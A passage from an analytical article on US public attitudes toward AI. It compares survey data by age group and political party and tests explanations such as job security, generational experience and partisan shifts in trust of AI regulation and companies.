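Older people may also see more to gain from AI, especially in medicine. In Annenberg's first survey, 63% of people aged 50 to 64 expected AI to benefit medical research, compared with 43% of those under 30. A worried person with such hopes could switch to Pew's mixed answer. But people 65 and older were just as hopeful about medical research, and they remain the most concerned group in Pew's survey.

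### Secure careers

The Bloomberg story about Pew's August results contrasted young people entering work with established workers who were warming to AI. Axios (2026) had made a similar argument in May about millennials, who were roughly 30 to 45. In a Harris Poll survey, 33% of millennials believed AI would harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 42% of Gen Z. Axios says millennials are relatively confident because they are established in their jobs and better with technology than older generations.

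The job security explanation fits Gen X poorly. Gen X has had longer than millennials to get established, yet 39% of its members expected harm, nearly as many as in Gen Z. Gen X also makes up most of Pew's 50-to-64-year-olds, the group whose concern fell. Axios may be right that technical skill made the difference for millennials, but in that case job security isn't the explanation.

Annenberg's results don't show confidence among people in their thirties and forties. In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked people how worried they were about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. The last column excludes people who weren't working.

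| Age | Worried, all (%) | Not working (%) | Worried, among workers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 29 | 13 | 33 |
| 30–49 | 44 | 8 | 48 |
| 50–64 | 28 | 30 | 40 |
| 65+ | 8 | 73 | 30 |

Workers aged 30 to 49 were the most worried, and the gap between them and the youngest workers is probably too large to be chance. The gap between the youngest workers and those aged 50 to 64 could be chance, because each of those groups had only about 200 workers in the sample. But the results don't suggest that people in their fifties felt safer than people starting out. A 40-year-old with a mortgage and children may be more afraid of losing a job than a 22-year-old, even if the 40-year-old is less likely to lose it.

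A Deutsche Bank survey of 10,000 people in the United States and five European countries in the summer of 2025 suggests the opposite. According to Fortune (2025), 24% of workers aged 18 to 34 rated their concern about losing their job to AI at 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 10% of those 55 and older. The Deutsche Bank and Annenberg surveys differ in their countries, age ranges and wording. Deutsche Bank's figure counts only strong concern, while Annenberg's includes people who were "somewhat worried." Older workers may worry less intensely, or those close to retirement may expect to leave before AI affects them.

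Concern didn't fall in Pew's 30-to-49 group, although payroll records give people in mid-career some reason for confidence. It did fall among people aged 50 to 64, even as they grew slightly more pessimistic about jobs. Career security also explains little about the views of people 65 and older, most of whom have stopped working.

Hannah Calhoon, head of AI innovation at the job site Indeed, offered the hypothesis in early 2024 that a different kind of experience makes older workers less afraid for their jobs. She told Fortune (2024) that they "have seen this story before," with the arrival of personal computers and the internet. Applied to Pew's question, her hypothesis would also have to explain 2023, when the same people, with the same memories, became 16 points more concerned in less than eight months. Experience might have helped them recover from the shock faster, but people 65 and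 older, who have at least as much of it, didn't recover.

### Did the parties trade places?

In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time*. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%, counting independents who lean toward each party, according to Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Concern among Democrats had been 31% in 2021. The flat national figure since 2023 therefore combines a fall among Republicans with a rise among Democrats.

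Axios offers a political explanation, suggesting that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans and that younger voters lean left. In the Harris survey, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably, compared with 43% of all voters.

The parties have also moved in opposite directions on who can be trusted to control AI. The table gives the percentage of each party with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

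| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

*Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, an ABC News article (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), suggests that Republicans' and Democrats' views of regulation may have diverged because a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican is now. Their views of companies also diverged, though by less. The change of president could explain this too, if people have come to associate AI companies with the president. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap is now 12 points.

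Because young adults lean Democratic, these shifts could have pushed the age groups apart, but this is an inference. Anderson and Bishop report results by party, and Kennedy and colleagues report them by age and by party, but neither source gives results by age within each party. The 2025 Fox poll found some of the largest increases in worry among voters under 30, liberals and Democrats, but these groups overlap, so its results don't separate the effect of age from that of politics.

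Between 2023 and 2025, concern rose 5 points among Democrats and fell 9 among Republicans. Suppose young adults were 60% Democratic and 40% Republican, people aged 50 to 64 were the reverse, and people of all ages moved with their party. Concern would then have fallen by about 0.6 points among the young and 3.4 among the older group, a difference of 2.8 points. In fact it rose by 5 points among the young and fell by 7 among the older group, a difference of 12. Party could therefore account for around a quarter of that difference, mostly by lowering concern among older people, but not for the rise among the young.

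The party difference is also too small to create much of a gap between age groups. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, a difference of 5 points. The difference between adults under 30 and those 65 and older was 17 points.

Party could matter more than this if its effect varied by age, for example if young Democrats turned against AI while older Democrats didn't. Pew's existing surveys could test that. The June 2025 survey included 761 adults under 30, and if they were split evenly between the parties, each half would have a margin of error of about 6 points. That would be precise enough to show whether young Republicans' views had shifted with those of their party or their age group.
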